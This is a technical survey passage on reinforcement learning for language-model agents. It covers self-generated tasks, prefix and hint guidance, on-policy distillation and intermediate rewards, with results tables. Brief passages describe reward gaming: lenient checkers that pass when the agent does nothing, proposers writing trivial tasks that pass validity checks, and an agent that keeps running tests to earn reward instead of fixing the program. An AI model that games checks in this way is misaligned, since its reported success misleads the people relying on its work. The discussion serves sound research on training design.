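In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B write tasks for four environments: calculation with specialized tools, browsing of artificial web pages, and customer service for a shop and for an airline. Each task has an instruction, a checking function, an example solution and three failure cases. In a shop task, the agent might have to exchange a water bottle for a glass one, and a failure case would exchange it for the wrong item. A filter runs all the code and keeps a task only if the example solution passes the check and every failure case fails it.

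The same model then produced 12,000 rollouts on 800 of these tasks and trained on the successful rollouts. The table gives success rates in percent on separate, human-written test tasks.

| Environment | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@4 before | pass@4 after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calculation | 20.3 | 31.8 | 43.8 | 62.5 |
| Web browsing | 16.2 | 44.9 | 42.1 | 67.6 |
| Shop | 8.9 | 13.0 | 15.7 | 25.2 |
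| Airline | 2.5 | 4.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Average | 12.0 | 23.5 | 27.9 | 41.3 |

Web browsing accounts for more than 60% of the average gain. Much of what the model learned was specific to one environment, such as asking customers for their email address before looking up an account. Training a single model on all four environments gave an average of 23.0%, so learning the skills for one environment hardly helped with the others.

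An earlier method, Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE), reached only 12.9% with the same model. Its proposer writes tasks from the documentation and the first screen without exploring further, and the model itself judges success. Zhou and colleagues also compared the two methods by having the smaller model imitate all of a larger model's demonstrations, successful or not. The checkers didn't affect training in this comparison, and the gap shrank from 10.6 points to 2.1. Reliable checkers may therefore explain more of the advantage than exploration does, although poorly written tasks probably also do less damage when a strong model demonstrates them.

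Writing tasks this way takes a lot of compute. In each customer-service environment, it took 32 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 24 hours for the rollouts.

### Tasks from curiosity and from failure

CuES reverses the usual order by acting first and writing the task afterwards. An exploring agent prefers actions it hasn't yet tried in similar situations. A model then takes consecutive steps from the agent's record and writes a goal that those steps achieve, such as following every artist in a certain genre on a music app. Another agent carries out the steps again, and a judge accepts the task only if this second attempt reaches the goal. About 62% of candidate tasks passed on AppWorld, but only 17% on the shopping benchmark WebShop.

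Training on the accepted tasks raised a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 14.3% to 45.2% on AppWorld, from 23.7% to 64.1% on WebShop and from 31.5% to 44.2% on the function-calling benchmark BFCL. Mai and colleagues take this as evidence that generated tasks can replace human-written ones. But they mainly compare the trained model with untrained models, which doesn't show how well the same model would do after training on the human-written tasks. Pu and colleagues reached 86.9% on the same AppWorld test set after training on the benchmark's own tasks, although they used a newer model, a larger interaction budget at test time and a different training setup.

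AgentEvolver, whose public code includes CuES, combines a self-generated curriculum with a judge that scores individual steps, according to Pu and colleagues. Any gain could therefore come from the step scores as well as the tasks.

WebRL, an early system for web-browsing agents, built new tasks from ones the agent had failed. Failed tasks show what the policy can't yet do, but a close variant can be just as hard, so the new task has to cover only part of the original or be an easier version of it.

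In work by Chen and colleagues, a model redesigned its own grid-navigation environment, also starting from failures, which it received as counts for each grid size. The policy found valid routes for three characters 51.7% of the time when the current trained model did the redesigning, compared with 45.2% when the original base model did. In its first redesign, the base model dropped the four largest grid sizes. The trained model kept all eight sizes and gave little weight only to the smallest and the largest.

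More information did not always help the designer. Adding a full description of the training algorithm and its settings lowered the result from 51.7% to 38.8%, slightly below the result for a random configuration. When the prompt included the model's summary of its earlier reasoning, the model tended to follow the summary instead of the new failure counts.

### Rewarding the proposer

Other systems train the proposer too, usually by rewarding tasks of middling difficulty. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start with two copies of a base model and train them in turn. The proposer writes a mathematics question, the solver answers it 10 times, and the proposer's reward before any penalty for repetition is

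r = 1 − 2 × |p − 1/2|

where p is the share of answers that match the most common one. No one supplies the correct answer, so the most common answer serves as the label. The solver then trains on questions where between 3 and 7 of its 10 answers agreed.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses one model as both proposer and solver, and uses Python to determine the answers. The proposer writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The solver sees part of this and has to predict the output, find an input that gives a stated output, or reconstruct the program from examples. The proposer's reward is 1 − p, where p is the solver's success rate, or 0 if every attempt fails.

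| Solver's measured rate (p) | Reward in *R-Zero* | Reward in *Absolute Zero* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.2 | 0.1 |

In practice, the Absolute Zero reward favors moderately hard tasks, and the number of attempts the solver makes determines how hard. Extremely hard tasks usually receive no reward because every attempt fails. If a task's true success rate is s and the solver makes n attempts, the expected reward is (1 − s) − (1 − s)^n. With eight attempts, this is 0.07 at a success rate of 1%, reaches a maximum of 0.65 at about 26%, and falls to 0.50 at 50%.

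Training a 7-billion-parameter coding model on programs it wrote itself raised its average on programming and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2% to 50.4%. Most of the benefit seems to come from having checkable tasks rather than from rewarding the proposer. For a general 7-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 39.8% to 46.8% with the proposer's reward and to 45.4% without it. In *R-Zero*, questions from an untrained proposer gave about a third of the full improvement for a 4-billion-parameter model and about two-thirds for an 8-billion-parameter model. These results fit the evidence on curricula in the previous section, where the range of tasks mattered more than their order.

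Later papers extend the loop to other kinds of task. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains search agents on questions that a proposer writes, and reports matching or exceeding strong baselines trained on curated questions. *MM-Zero* (2026) adds a third role that writes code to draw images, so that a model can practice visual reasoning without existing images. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge, *G-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to open-ended writing, and *LongZero* (2026) trains reasoning over long texts.

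### How self-generated tasks go wrong

An unsolvable task gets the same scores as a very hard one, because every rollout fails. In the shop environment, models wrote instructions to return orders that didn't exist. Requiring a working example solution removes many such tasks, but Zhou and colleagues found that it also increased the share of tasks with checkers that were too lenient. These tasks are more likely to pass the filter because a checker that accepts almost anything will also accept the example solution. Some checkers passed even when the agent had done nothing.

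Adding the failure cases eliminated false passes in the 50 rollouts that one researcher reviewed by hand, but with a sample that small, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. The stricter filter accepted only 5.2% of the tasks the model wrote. Many of the accepted tasks still had incomplete instructions, such as a request to return "one of my latest orders" without naming the order. On the calculation tasks, training on the same number of carefully checked tasks built from human-written examples gave better results.

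Running a task's checker before the agent acts is an easy way to catch the worst faults. Human-written tasks need this test too, since 40% of the airline tasks in the original benchmark counted as solved when the agent did nothing. Zhou and colleagues removed those tasks from their experiments.

Trivial tasks can pass every validity check. To make problems harder over time, Zhao and colleagues asked the proposer to write programs that built on its earlier ones. It often wrote a program that returned the earlier program's result, which added no difficulty. Comparing the two programs' outputs would catch this, but Zhao and colleagues didn't test it.

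A proposer can also find one kind of question that earns a good reward and keep writing it. *R-Zero* groups questions with similar wording and lowers each question's reward by its group's share of the batch, so near-copies that make up 30% of a batch each lose 0.3. Without this penalty, the 4-billion-parameter model's average math score fell from 49.1% to 45.8%. Because the penalty depends only on wording, a proposer could still reuse the same calculation in different stories. *Absolute Zero* instead shows the proposer some of its past tasks and asks for something different. Removing those examples lowered the overall average from 46.8% to 43.8%, but adding a reward for variety made no clear difference.

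Extra rollouts don't make up for having too few different tasks. When the model trained on only 200 of the calculation tasks it had written, more rollouts per task improved success on those tasks but slightly lowered it on the test set. With 800 tasks, more rollouts improved success on both.

### How long the gains last

*R-Zero* gives the clearest figures on how long improvement lasts. Each round trains the solver for 15 steps, and the table shows average accuracy in percent on mathematics benchmarks.

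| Model size | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 4 billion | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

Most of the gain came in the first round. The largest model improved for three rounds and then lost about 40% of its gain, but every model ended well above its starting point.

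Unreliable labels are one likely cause of the decline. As the questions got harder, the solver's most common answer, which was used as the label, was right less often. Measured against GPT-4o's answers, label accuracy fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. With Gemini as the judge, it fell from 71% to 49% over the same rounds and to 42% in the fourth. But Huang and colleagues don't think this fully explains the decline, because the smallest model stopped improving when about 70% of its labels were right, while the largest was still improving at 49%. They suggest that training only on self-generated data also reduces variety and amplifies the model's biases.

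Using a single model for both roles made the decline start earlier. The single model's accuracy peaked at 47.3% in the first round and fell to 43.9% by the fourth, and its labels were less accurate throughout. *Absolute Zero* also uses a single model, but its 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions were still improving on tasks like those in training after 200 steps. Python's answers stay correct however hard the programs get, which may explain the difference. The two systems use different batch sizes and tests, so their step counts aren't directly comparable.

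Training on self-generated questions can still help before training on human-labeled ones. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 49.0% after training on labeled problems alone and 51.3% when two rounds of *R-Zero* came first. With a third round before the labeled problems, the score fell to 49.6%, so a trainer should test the policy after each round and keep the best version.

### Can the proposer get beyond the base model?

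A proposer that starts from the same base model as the solver has the same prior, so if the solver rarely tries an approach, the proposer may rarely write a task that requires it. The loop can take the policy beyond these habits only if something other than the shared prior introduces the missing approaches.

When a model generates its own tasks, the environment is the most plausible source of information that the model couldn't reliably have worked out alone. In *Absolute Zero*, a model can write a program whose output it rarely predicts correctly, and it is still rewarded when a prediction matches the result of running the program in Python. CuES can turn an accidental result into a goal, so the exploring agent doesn't have to plan the outcome in advance. A model can also create a repair task by breaking a program, which takes less skill than repairing it.

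*R-Zero* has no such outside check, and its labels can penalize the behavior that exploration needs. Suppose five of the solver's ten answers are the same wrong answer, one is correct, and the other four are all different. The question falls within the training range, the repeated wrong answer becomes the label, and the correct answer scores 0, so training makes the wrong answer more common.

The proposer's questions also stayed within the base model's range. They did get harder for a fixed solver: the solver from the first round answered 59% of that round's questions correctly and 47% of the third round's. But the base model, before this training, answered 48% of the first set and 44% of the third. With 200 questions per set, that 4-point difference could be chance.

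Requiring an example solution imposes another limit, because the proposer has to solve its own task before the solver can practice on it. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote the shop tasks, the filter narrowed the range of solution lengths, but this didn't happen with the 70-billion-parameter version. A weak proposer's mistakes may therefore eliminate many of its more unusual tasks. Inserting a bug into working code avoids this problem because the solution already exists.

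Outside documents could supply ideas that the model wouldn't produce unprompted. A proposer that reads a bug report about clock changes can write a task about them, even if it wouldn't have thought of the subject itself. *Dr. Zero* uses search to get material, and SPICE, a method cited in *G-Zero*, runs self-play on a corpus of documents. But when Zhao and colleagues replaced their model's first self-written programs with ones from LeetCode, a collection of programming exercises, coding scores rose sooner but leveled off at about the same point, and mathematics scores were lower. They changed only the starting examples, so a steady supply of documents might have a larger effect.

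The trained grid designer outperformed its base model, which suggests that skills accumulated during training could also help. However, the designer could only adjust settings that people had built into the generator. *Absolute Zero* tried to build on accumulated skills more directly by asking the proposer to combine its earlier programs, but this made no significant difference.

The strong CuES results don't settle the question, because a different model, Alibaba's qwen-plus, generated the tasks, and any new behavior could have come from that model's prior. *Agent0* criticizes earlier self-training systems for being limited by the model's inherent capabilities, and adds tools and multi-step interaction to get around this. In the Self-Challenging experiments, the same model generated and attempted the tasks, and its pass@4 rose along with its pass@1. But four attempts are too few to show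 that its capability boundary widened.

A step that needs a rare idea is the hardest case. In the version of the 50-step repair that succeeds once in about 1,600 rollouts, ten attempts have a 0.6% chance of producing at least one success. A proposer that inserts this bug would almost always get no reward, as with an impossible task, and training would steer it toward other bugs. To keep such a task in training, a trainer could exempt it from the difficulty reward when a known repair proves that it is solvable, and help the solver reach that repair.

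## Starting closer to success with demonstrations and hints

On some tasks, the policy never succeeds within a practical number of attempts, and the training set may contain no easier tasks that build the missing skill. The trainer can then use privileged information, which is help that is available to the policy during training but not after deployment. It usually comes from a reference solution or a stronger model. Methods differ in how much they reveal, from a complete demonstration to corrections of the policy's own attempts.

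### Imitating whole solutions first

Fine-tuning the model on successful demonstrations before reinforcement learning can teach it behavior that it would almost never sample on its own, and on some tasks reinforcement learning fails without this step. *Cell-o1* (2025), which trains models on puzzles about single-cell biology, reports no meaningful progress from reinforcement learning alone, because the model kept writing invalid answers that earned zero or negative reward. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) describes a similar result for the web agent WebSailor, which reached much higher final performance when it began with a modest amount of fine-tuning on demonstrations. In *AdaReasoner* (2026), starting with demonstrations added 25 and 20 points on two visual reasoning tasks with well-defined solutions.

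In other work, imitation has only made training more stable. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) found about the same final accuracy with and without imitation, but runs without it occasionally collapsed into garbled tool calls.

Imitation can also lower the final result by narrowing what the model tries afterwards. In *RL Starts before RL* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to imitate a stronger model's verified solutions raised its average on eight text benchmarks from 36.5% to 37.8%. After reinforcement learning, however, it scored 47.5%, while a model that had skipped imitation scored 51.9%. Imitation had cut the model's entropy from 0.97 to 0.24 at words that typically steer reasoning, leaving it far fewer alternatives to explore.

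Gentler imitation may reduce this drawback. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that a more conservative form of fine-tuning leaves higher entropy and, despite a slower start, outperforms standard imitation after reinforcement learning. *ASTER* (2026) gets a similar effect from demonstrations with many tool calls. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) train the model to predict the tools' outputs as well as the demonstrator's actions. After imitation, their model performed about as well as a conventionally trained one, but it kept more entropy during GRPO. Imitation therefore makes most sense when the base model's success rate is close to zero or it can't produce valid actions. If groups already contain some successes, it's worth comparing against a run without imitation.

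### Completing a partial solution

A partial solution can help the policy reach a reward without training it to copy anyone's text. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) tested this on mathematics problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had failed in all 128 attempts. For each problem, they tried prefixes of a reference solution at several evenly spaced lengths and chose the shortest that let the model succeed at least once. If no prefix worked, they used a random one shorter than a quarter of the solution.

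Training then mixes equal numbers of guided and unguided versions of these problems. In the guided version, the prompt contains the prefix and an instruction to study it and finish the solution. Both versions use the same outcome reward, and the model trains only on text it wrote itself.

Qu and colleagues explain why practice with a prefix helps the model solve problems without one by dividing the unguided problem into reaching a promising intermediate point and finishing from there. Guided rollouts teach the second part. Once the policy can finish reliably, an unguided rollout earns a reward whenever it reaches such a point, and training can reinforce the steps that led there. Models that reason at length also tend to revisit earlier steps, so guided rollouts include practice from points near the start of the problem.

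Qu and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the prompt. When they told the model not to repeat or paraphrase anything in the prefix, it solved more guided problems but fewer unguided ones. Revisiting the given steps therefore seems to be part of how the model transfers the skill to unguided problems.

The table gives results in percent. The hard problems are the ones used in training, here without prefixes, and HMMT is a separate competition.

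| Training | Hard, pass@1 | Hard, pass@16 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 | 29.1 |
| GRPO on hard problems | 13.6 | 32.9 | 31.0 |
| POPE | 15.5 | 42.5 | 37.8 |
| Imitation of full solutions | 2.0 | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| GRPO, 1,000 easy problems added | 2.2 | 25.1 | 37.0 |
| POPE, 1,000 easy problems added | 14.0 | 36.4 | 40.5 |

Plain GRPO did surprisingly well, which shows that these problems weren't out of reach. The base model succeeded on 0.6% of attempts when sampled again, enough to produce an occasional group with both successes and failures. POPE's larger advantage is at pass@16, where it solved problems that plain GRPO still missed. Some of that advantage could come from memorizing the prefixes, so the gain on HMMT is better evidence of a general skill.

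Adding easy problems made plain GRPO do worse on the hard ones, whereas easier graphs got failing training to work for Prakash and Buvanesh. The results probably differ because of what the easy tasks had in common with the hard ones. In an experiment with just two problems, Qu and colleagues found that an unrelated easy problem slowed learning on the hard one much more than a related one did.

### Solution length as a dial

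Longer prefixes make a problem easier, so difficulty can be adjusted by changing the prefix length. In *Off-Context GRPO*, Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026) measured an average reward of 0.091 on hard problems from the MATH dataset with no prefix, and 0.790 with the full reference solution in the prompt, when the model still got about a fifth of its answers wrong.

POPE sets each problem's dial once, so a prefix that suits the base model may later make the problem too easy. AdaPrefix-GRPO, the method in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, keeps adjusting it to hold the success rate near 50%, where signal coverage peaks:

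1. Before training, four rollouts on each of 512 problems at five prefix lengths show which length gives about 50% success.
2. Another four rollouts on every problem estimate its difficulty. Harder problems get prefixes up to 15 percentage points longer than the common length, and easier ones get shorter prefixes.
3. Every 10 updates, the system compares the recent success rate with 50% and changes the common length by at most 5 points.
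4. Over the last fifth of training, the maximum length shrinks to zero, so the policy finishes by practicing without help.

The third step is to draw a straight line through the last two measurements. If prefixes of 40% gave a success rate of 44% and prefixes of 45% gave 47%, the line reaches a 50% success rate at a prefix length of 50%.

With the same training compute, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 48.2% of held-out problems without prefixes, compared with 30.1% after plain GRPO and 36.2% after training with fixed prefixes. In a guided rollout, the model writes only the rest of the solution, so the same compute covered about 2.1 passes over the data instead of one. The trained model's unaided answers were also shorter, averaging 4,400 tokens instead of 7,900.

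The budget leaves out the rollouts in the first two steps, which number about 37,000, compared with 57,000 in the plain GRPO run. They involve no parameter updates, which take three-quarters of the compute for each token, so they would add at most about a sixth to the budget if they were as long as GRPO's rollouts. That's too little to explain an 18-point gap. Other runs on the same model and data can also reuse the measurements.

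After training, the model also solved about 17% of the problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. But a model with a success rate of up to 17% per attempt could plausibly fail 16 times in a row, so the base model may have been able to solve some of these problems.

### Self-written hints

A hint in the prompt can reveal less than a prefix, for example by describing a plan without carrying it out. In *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the model being trained writes its own hints, but it still needs outside information because it writes each one by condensing a reference solution. The system uses hints only when every rollout in a group fails, and raises their strength through three levels until a rollout succeeds.

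Hints that the current policy wrote worked better than hints from the original model or a stronger one. Liao and colleagues attribute this to calibration, since a fixed hint can reveal too much as the policy improves, while a new one can match what is currently difficult for it. Preparing ten different hints per problem in advance added 0.9 points, and newly written hints scored another 2 points higher, so variety explains only part of the benefit.

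Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose by a modest 1.2 to 2.0 points over GRPO, depending on the model, and training a 7-billion-parameter model took 2.3 times as long. A faster version, which chooses the hint level from the previous pass over the data, took 1.2 times as long and kept part of the gain.

### When the help disappears

A policy trained with help may learn to depend on it. If a prompt tells the agent that the scheduling bug is in the shared time function, training can reward careful editing of that function without making the agent more likely to find the bug without the hint. POPE counters this by mixing in unguided problems, and AdaPrefix-GRPO does so by withdrawing the prefixes.

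Agrawal and colleagues instead correct the update. They call guided rollouts "off-context" because the policy generates them from a different prompt than the one it will face in use. Their method, OC-GRPO, weights each token by

π(token | problem, earlier tokens) / π_old(token | problem, help, earlier tokens)

where π_old is the policy that generated the rollout. A token that the policy would have written anyway gets a weight near 1. In a successful rollout, a token that only the help made likely gets much less credit.

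This correction has a drawback on the hardest problems. Suppose the policy succeeds with probability p unaided and q with help. For whole responses, the exact correction multiplies the credit for successes by p/q on average, and the penalty for failures by (1 − p)/(1 − q). If p is 1% and q is 50%, the credit for successes falls to 2% of its original value and the penalty for failures nearly doubles. OC-GRPO applies the ratio token by token, which is milder because most tokens in a successful rollout don't depend on the help.

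The table compares average pass@1, in percent, on three sets of test problems and on the 595 hard training problems. The POPE results come from Agrawal and colleagues' own implementation.

| Model size | GRPO, test | POPE, test | OC-GRPO, test | GRPO, hard | POPE, hard | OC-GRPO, hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 billion | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.7 | 1.0 | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| 3 billion | 23.5 | 24.0 | 25.2 | 1.0 | 6.1 | 1.3 |
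| 1.5 billion | 17.6 | 17.9 | 19.4 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 2.5 |

OC-GRPO did best on test problems at every size, but it learned less than POPE on the hard training problems, especially with the 3-billion-parameter model. Two other guided methods without the correction scored below plain GRPO at both smaller sizes, which fits the idea that small models have more trouble transferring guided practice. The evidence for this is thin because each result for the smaller models comes from a single run and two of the four shortfalls were only 0.1 points.

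Leaving the hint out of the update does not replace the correction. When Liao and colleagues generated rollouts with hints but updated the policy as if there had been none, accuracy fell from 59.2% to 56.5%.

### Restarting from a saved state

An agent can also start from a later state of the environment instead of reading part of a solution. Go-Explore (2019), a method for tasks with very rare rewards, popularized the idea of returning to promising states. It records the states it reaches, returns to a promising one and explores from there. Qu and colleagues describe their own approach as related to Go-Explore, but theirs uses text to steer the model to a similar point without resetting anything.

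In the scheduling repair, a trainer could carry out the first 40 steps of a known fix, save the sandbox and let the agent finish. At 90% success per step, the agent completes the last 10 steps 35% of the time, which is often enough to learn from. Once the agent completes each of those steps 99% of the time, the trainer can move the start back to step 30, from which the agent succeeds 32% of the time. R3, a 2024 method for reasoning problems, moves the starting point back along a demonstration in this way.

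As with branching and curricula, restarts don't make a step that needs a rare idea any easier to discover.

### Corrections from a stronger teacher

In on-policy distillation, the student (the policy in training) makes its own attempts and a stronger model, the teacher, grades every token. For each rollout, training reduces

L = Σ KL(π(· | h_t) ‖ π_teacher(· | h_t))

where the sum runs over the tokens the student wrote and h_t is everything before token t. As *Learning to Foresee* (2026) notes, this gives a learning signal at every token. The student can therefore learn from a group in which every rollout fails. It also gets advice on recovering from its own mistakes, which a teacher's flawless demonstration may never show.

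Qiao, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Imitation to Reward Discovery*, prove that a small enough L guarantees some successes:

student's success rate ≥ teacher's success rate − √(L/2)

If the teacher succeeds 60% of the time and L averages 0.02 per rollout, the student succeeds at least 50% of the time. But L adds up over the whole rollout. With 10,000 tokens, the average difference per token would have to be two millionths, so the guarantee is of little use for long tasks in practice.

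Their experiments provide stronger evidence. A 4-billion-parameter student learned from a 32-billion-parameter teacher for 40 steps, then trained with GRPO for 60. The table shows results on unseen tasks. ALFWorld results are success rates in percent, and ScienceWorld results are scores out of 100 that include partial credit.

| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distillation only, 100 steps | 53.5 | 55.2 |
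| GRPO only, 100 steps | 86.6 | 61.2 |
| Imitation of successful demonstrations, then GRPO | 87.8 | 63.6 |
| Distillation, then GRPO | 96.7 | 68.2 |

Distillation alone performed worse than training with outcome rewards, but it prepared the student well for that training. On a set of ScienceWorld tasks, distillation raised pass@64 from 35.9% to 90.6%, while imitating successful demonstrations left it unchanged. Combining the two methods exceeded 80% success on familiar ALFWorld tasks after 19.6 GPU-hours, including the teacher's, while the alternatives needed at least 29.6.

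Better coverage can't be the whole explanation. In Dong and colleagues' text experiment, distillation barely changed the student's pass@64, yet the student averaged 59.2% after reinforcement learning, more than 7 points higher than with reinforcement learning alone. Unlike imitation, distillation kept entropy as high as in the base model. The researchers suggest that distillation shifts probability toward better lines of reasoning while keeping alternatives available during reinforcement learning.

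Distillation beat outcome rewards most clearly where successes were rarest. Men and colleagues compared the two on the crafting puzzles described earlier and got these results, in percent, after training on long tasks.

| Pretraining patterns | Distillation, average | GRPO, average | Distillation, pass@8 | GRPO, pass@8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 sound, 4 poor | 41.3 | 38.5 | 46.4 | 54.7 |
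| 4 sound, 8 poor | 33.8 | 13.6 | 38.3 | 21.6 |

With the better pretraining data, GRPO solved more tasks in eight attempts than distillation did, because distillation had made the student's attempts more alike. Distillation did better on both measures when the data was poorer. *ToolOPD* (2026) combines the teacher's signal with the task's outcome and reports better results on long tool-use tasks than either reinforcement learning or distillation alone.

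The teacher also has to suit the student. When Men and colleagues used a teacher that knew different recipes for the same items, the student lost some of its own knowledge without properly learning the teacher's.

Whether distillation can teach a student model a rare idea depends partly on how the teacher model scores the student's output. If it scores only the tokens that the student sampled, the idea has to appear in a rollout before training can reinforce it. If training compares the two models' full probabilities over possible next tokens, it can make the idea more likely even when no rollout contains it. Men and colleagues compared only the student's 100 most likely tokens at each point, so training would not have directly raised the probability of an idea whose first token fell outside those 100.

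## Rewarding intermediate progress

An intermediate reward scores partial progress before a task is finished. When every rollout in a group fails, it can give the failures different scores, so that the policy learns from a group that would otherwise provide no training signal. This can help training find solutions it would otherwise miss. When some rollouts succeed, an intermediate reward can show which of their steps deserve credit, but this only speeds up learning from solutions the policy has already found.

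Many step-scoring methods can't help when every attempt in a group fails, because they score a step by the successes that follow it. One of them, VinePPO, runs several continuations from before and after each step and scores the step by the change in their success rate. Prakash and Buvanesh tested it on their path-finding task. On small graphs, which the model initially solved about 20% of the time, VinePPO learned in fewer updates than ordinary training. On the hard graphs, every continuation failed, so every step scored zero.

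Prakash and Buvanesh also tried Progress Rewards, in which a different model writes the continuations. With helper models that solved about 65% and 85% of the hard graphs, half or more of the step scores were nonzero. The policy still never solved a hard graph, and its outputs often degenerated into repeated characters. They suspect that the helpers behaved too differently from the policy for their scores to help it.

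### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Adding a reward can change which behavior scores best. An agent that earns a point each time it runs the tests may keep running them instead of fixing the program. Potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999, avoids this. The designer chooses a function Φ, the potential, that estimates how promising each state is. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

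F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Training for language models usually sets it to 1. The extra rewards along a rollout then cancel in pairs, leaving only Φ(final state) − Φ(first state). The standard form sets the potential to zero at the end of every rollout, so this total is −Φ(first state) whatever the agent did. Every rollout of a task gets the same constant, so the best policy stays the best.

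The same property that makes shaping safe also prevents it from ranking one failure above another by total reward. Suppose the potential in the scheduling repair counts how many of five stages the agent has finished. An agent that finishes three stages and then fails earns +1 three times and −3 at the end, for a total of 0. An agent that fails immediately also gets 0. Under GRPO with one score per rollout, a group of failures therefore still gives no signal. Shaping can, however, speed up algorithms that learn from each step's reward as it arrives.

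### Progressive point matching

Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, let failed rollouts keep their partial credit. Their method needs a reference solution for each task, which a language model breaks into n reasoning points. A reasoning point is an intermediate result that later work can use without repeating its derivation, such as a proved lemma. The last point is the goal. If s is the set of points a rollout has reached so far, then

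φ(s) = the number of reference points in s

reward for a segment = φ(s after the segment) − φ(s before it)

A segment is one turn, or a fixed-length chunk when the model writes a single long answer. The rewards add up to the number of points reached by the end.

A plain count would penalize unusual solutions. With ten points, a rollout that reaches nine and then fails would earn 9, while one that solves the problem by another route might match only the final answer and earn 1. The method therefore also uses a graph of which points depend on which. A point also counts as reached once the rollout has reached every point that depends on it, so reaching the goal counts every point as reached and earns the full reward of n. An agent that repairs the scheduling program without reproducing the bug still earns the full reward.

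The theoretical case for the method concerns the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradient, which is the size of its average divided by its standard deviation. Suppose the policy reaches each point with probability p once it has reached the points before it. The ratios then scale as follows:

| Reward | Signal-to-noise ratio |
| --- | --- |
| Final outcome only | p^(n/2) |
| Points, one total for the whole rollout | 1/√n, under some conditions on the graph |
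| Points, scored by segment, in a strict chain | roughly constant |
| Points, scored by segment, all independent | √n |

The number of rollouts needed for a clear update grows as the inverse square of this ratio. For outcome rewards, the inverse square is 1/p^n, which is also the average number of rollouts needed for one success. In Fu and colleagues' illustrative simulated task, the agent needed over 12 million samples to succeed once, which makes success about as rare as getting heads on 23 or 24 coin tosses in a row.

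Although the ratio is constant for a chain, the policy learns the early points first, which makes later ones reachable, much as in a curriculum. In the proof, a point's contribution to the average gradient is multiplied by p for each point before it. When p is 1/2, the 20th point in a chain contributes about 1/500,000 as much as the first.

The theorem also uses the same p for every point. If one step of the 50-step repair needs an idea that appears once in a thousand rollouts, point matching can make the earlier steps reliable and reward the idea when it appears, even if a later step fails. At best, this reduces the wait before the idea can be reinforced from about 1,600 rollouts to about 1,000.

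### What the optimality proof assumes

Fu and colleagues prove that point matching and outcome rewards have the same best policies. No rollout can earn more than n, and only a rollout that reaches the goal earns n. If some policy reaches the goal with probability 1, the best policies under either reward are therefore exactly those that do.

Without that assumption, the two rewards can rank policies differently. For example, a task might have ten points and no policy that can succeed more than 60% of the time. Policy A succeeds 60% of the time and otherwise reaches no points, so it averages 6.0 points. Policy B succeeds 50% of the time and otherwise reaches nine points, so it averages 9.5. Policy A therefore earns more under outcome rewards, while policy B earns more under point matching.

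The assumption is often harmless for a single task with predictable tools, because a policy could write out the reference solution every time. It fails if tools break at random or if the solution doesn't fit within the token limit. Fu and colleagues acknowledge the token-limit problem. When the limit is too short to finish the task, a policy can at best collect points. At medium limits, they found that the policy tends to guess an answer early and stop. They say their experiments on real mathematics problems fall into these two cases, so the theorem doesn't cover those experiments.

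Those experiments also depart from the proof in how they treat the goal. The proof requires that reaching the goal count as reaching every other point, but the model that builds the graphs is prompted not to let a final answer stand in for specific derivations or case analyses. A correct solution by an unusual route can therefore still lose credit.

### Long problems and nearly impossible ones

Fu and colleagues first tested the method on arithmetic puzzles and matrix operations spread over several turns, where its lead over outcome rewards grew with the number of turns. They then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on generated word problems in which the answer depends on a chain of quantities, using the same number of tokens for each kind of reward. The table gives success rates in percent by the number of operations a problem needs.

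| Training | 8 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 13.4 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Outcome reward only | 68.4 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| Points, one total per rollout | 75.8 | 33.4 | 8.9 |
| Points, scored by segment | 65.2 | 41.5 | 19.1 |

Scoring by segment did slightly worse than outcome rewards alone on the shortest problems and far better on the longer ones. All the runs scored by segment also included the outcome reward. When the researchers removed it, success on the longest problems fell from 19.1% to 6.3%, close to the untrained model's rate. Restoring GRPO's division by the standard deviation also lowered success, from 19.1% to 7.1%.

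The harder test used 382 mathematics problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had failed in all 16 attempts but solved at least once when given ten paragraphs of a reference solution. Training allowed 4,096 tokens per attempt, and the untrained model never solved any of the problems within that limit. The table shows results in percent on the same problems with 16,384 tokens.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@8 |
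| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| GRPO | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| POPE | 1.2 | 6.3 |
| Point matching, plain count | 2.1 | 9.3 |
| Point matching | 3.5 | 14.8 |

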